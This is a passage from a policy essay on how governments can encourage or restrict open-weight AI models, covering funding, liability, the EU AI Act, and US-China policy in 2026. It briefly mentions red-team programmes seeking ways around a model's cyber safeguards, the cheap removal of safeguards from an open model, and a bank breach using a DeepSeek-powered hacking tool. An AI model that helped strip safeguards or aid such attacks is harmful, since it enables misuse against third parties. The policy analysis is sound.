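Governments can also encourage openness by paying for it. Public computing lets universities train models that they have no commercial reason to keep closed. Universities trained Apertus, for example, on a Swiss public supercomputer. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, $152 million in funding and equipment to build fully open models for scientists.

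Public projects with budgets smaller than the cost of training one leading model can produce good research tools, but they can't match the most advanced models, which also limits the danger they create. A government that wanted a leading open model would have to spend far more, and would face the same decision as a private company about whether to release the weights.

Sharing data publicly can make it more useful. Biologists have deposited protein structures in a shared archive since 1971, and Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Funders can require researchers to share their findings. In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed to release new DNA sequences within 24 hours where possible. Celera, a private competitor, charged for some of its sequences until the public project had sequenced the same genes. The economist Heidi Williams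 estimated in 2013 that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30 per cent.

Grant conditions bind only the people who take the grants, and the leading AI companies don't need grants. A publication requirement with no exceptions could also force a scientist to publish a dangerous protocol. The best time to make an exception is at the start of a project, when the funder and the scientist can agree which results to hold back. American agencies have less room for such agreements because NSDD-189, a Reagan-era directive, makes classification the way to control the results of federally funded fundamental research.

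Governments can also favour openness through what they buy. In 2016 the White House told federal agencies to release at least a fifth of the new code written for them as open source. Three years later government auditors found that the Defense Department had released less than a tenth of its new code, partly because officials worried about security. A narrower requirement might work better. For example, a hospital system buying AI could insist on a model that several companies can host, so that no single supplier can cut off its access. But purchasing rules have little effect on developers whose main customers are private.

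### Protection from lawsuits

A researcher who probes a company's system without permission may break computer crime law, copyright law or the company's terms of use. Legal protection for good-faith research reduces that risk, which supports openness about flaws without requiring anyone to publish a model.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people who test computer security in good faith. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue outside researchers or close their accounts if they follow agreed rules. Some companies now invite particular kinds of testing. After the June order, for example, Anthropic began asking security researchers to report ways around Fable's cyber safeguards. Such programmes are useful, but the company still chooses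 what outsiders may test and can change the terms.

Liability safe harbours protect people who release technology from being sued over it. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, software makers can be liable for defects in their products. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The volunteers who maintain the open-source library Log4j could hardly continue their work if any company that used their code might sue them.

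The same protection from liability would be harder to justify for a company that releases a leading model. Software makers already patch too slowly because their customers bear much of the damage, and a developer with no liability would have even less reason to test carefully. Lawmakers could limit the protection to developers whose models had passed an independent evaluation, but that would encourage careful testing only if the evaluators were strict.

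The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a different exchange. AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. In return for this protection, they would have to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

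Under this trade, competitors could share safety findings that they now keep to themselves, and customers could plan around regular American releases. But the trade depends heavily on the evaluators. If they were too lenient, the schedule would add pressure to publish something dangerous. If every model failed their tests, the companies would be allowed to cooperate without giving the public anything in return.

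### The EU's exemptions

The EU's AI Act favours open models by exempting them from some of its rules. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documents for regulators and for the companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt if it publishes the weights, describes the architecture and releases the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exemption doesn't cover a model that its developer charges for or whose licence bans commercial use.

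The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission, which has been able to fine them since August 2026.

The threshold is easy to apply but is only a rough measure of danger. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the R1 model that surprised American companies in January 2025, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Distillation can produce a strong model with even less computing, and a small model trained on viruses could be dangerous far below the threshold. The Commission can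 classify a model below the threshold as systemic on other grounds, but only if it notices the danger.

Some of the duties are also poorly suited to open-weight models, because a developer that discovers a serious risk after publishing the weights can't withdraw them. Even so, the Act doesn't set a stricter standard for testing open models before release.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

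In 2025, the US administration's AI Action Plan urged the government to encourage open models. By late 2026, officials were worried that the best open models were Chinese. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions on Chinese AI companies were "on the table", according to an essay in Lawfare, but the government had not imposed any over open models.

On 18 November Reuters reported that the administration was considering a milder plan, which would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim was to embarrass companies into using fewer Chinese models without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, but said that it ran mostly on American models and used the Chinese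 ones only through American providers.

Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It had five main findings:

- American companies already use these models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
- They choose them for price, performance and the freedom to adapt them, and no American open model competes at the same price and quality.
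- Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.
- Beijing supports open release as a strategy to make other countries dependent.
- The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave.

The committees compare the models to network equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and good, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. An AI model may be harder to remove, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. This also complicates the disclosure plan, since a company may not know which model is inside the software it buys.

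The comparison exaggerates the danger in another respect, because a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, although it would lose access to later versions. The larger worry is misuse. The committees cite public reports that the attacker who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also estimate that anyone could remove the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI and the GLM models, for a few thousand dollars. The bank attack shows that open models can help with serious crimes, but it does not establish whether the attacker would have failed without one.

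The committees' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The others cover tracking which models companies use, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit extraction and working with allies. Building a strong American open model would address dependence better than misuse, because criminals could use it too. An article in Just Security on competition with China still supports the approach, arguing that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on some open model, so shutting down American ones would send those users to Chinese developers without slowing China.

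China's government also wants AI to be both open and controlled, and these aims conflict. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays controllable. Webster sees this as an unresolved tension rather than an endorsement of open weights at any cost. China's rules on generative AI likewise require the state to give equal emphasis to development and security.

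The Chinese government could stop the country's companies from publishing model weights, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead it to restrict open releases, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for restrictions. The House committees report that the government has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

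So far the United States and China have both been stricter with hosted models than with open ones. The United States kept Anthropic's newest models offline for more than two weeks but did not restrict Chinese open weights. China censors and monitors chatbots at home but lets companies publish weights that anyone abroad can retrain. Each government has controlled what it can reach most easily, but ease of control is a poor indicator of danger. If China did start to restrict releases, the two governments might be able to agree on a few abilities that neither wants in the models its companies publish.

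### Which instruments suit which conditions

The table below is a judgement based on how these instruments have worked so far. More than one condition can apply to the same technology. For example, if a model could help someone make a pandemic virus and foreign rivals were close to developing a similar one, it would need both a national licence and an international agreement, because the licence alone would delay attackers only until a company in another country published its model.

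| Condition | Instruments that suit it | Instruments likely to fail | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast fix is available | Protection for good-faith researchers; grants for maintenance; coordinated disclosure | Born-secret rules; export controls on findings | Others will find the flaw, and many defenders need to know about it |
| No fix is available | Approval before release, with quick court review; secrecy for a small class of information | Publication conditions without exceptions; blanket exemptions for open models | Delay is the main protection, and nobody can undo a release |
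| Rivals are close behind | Chip controls; shared international tests; permission to cooperate on safety | Bans on one country's open weights; orders against a single company | Users and attackers can switch to a rival's model |
| One developer is dominant | Public computing and data; purchasing rules that require a choice of hosts; inspection of internal models | Licences that only a large company can afford; safe harbours with nothing in return | Restriction can work, but it adds to the leader's power |
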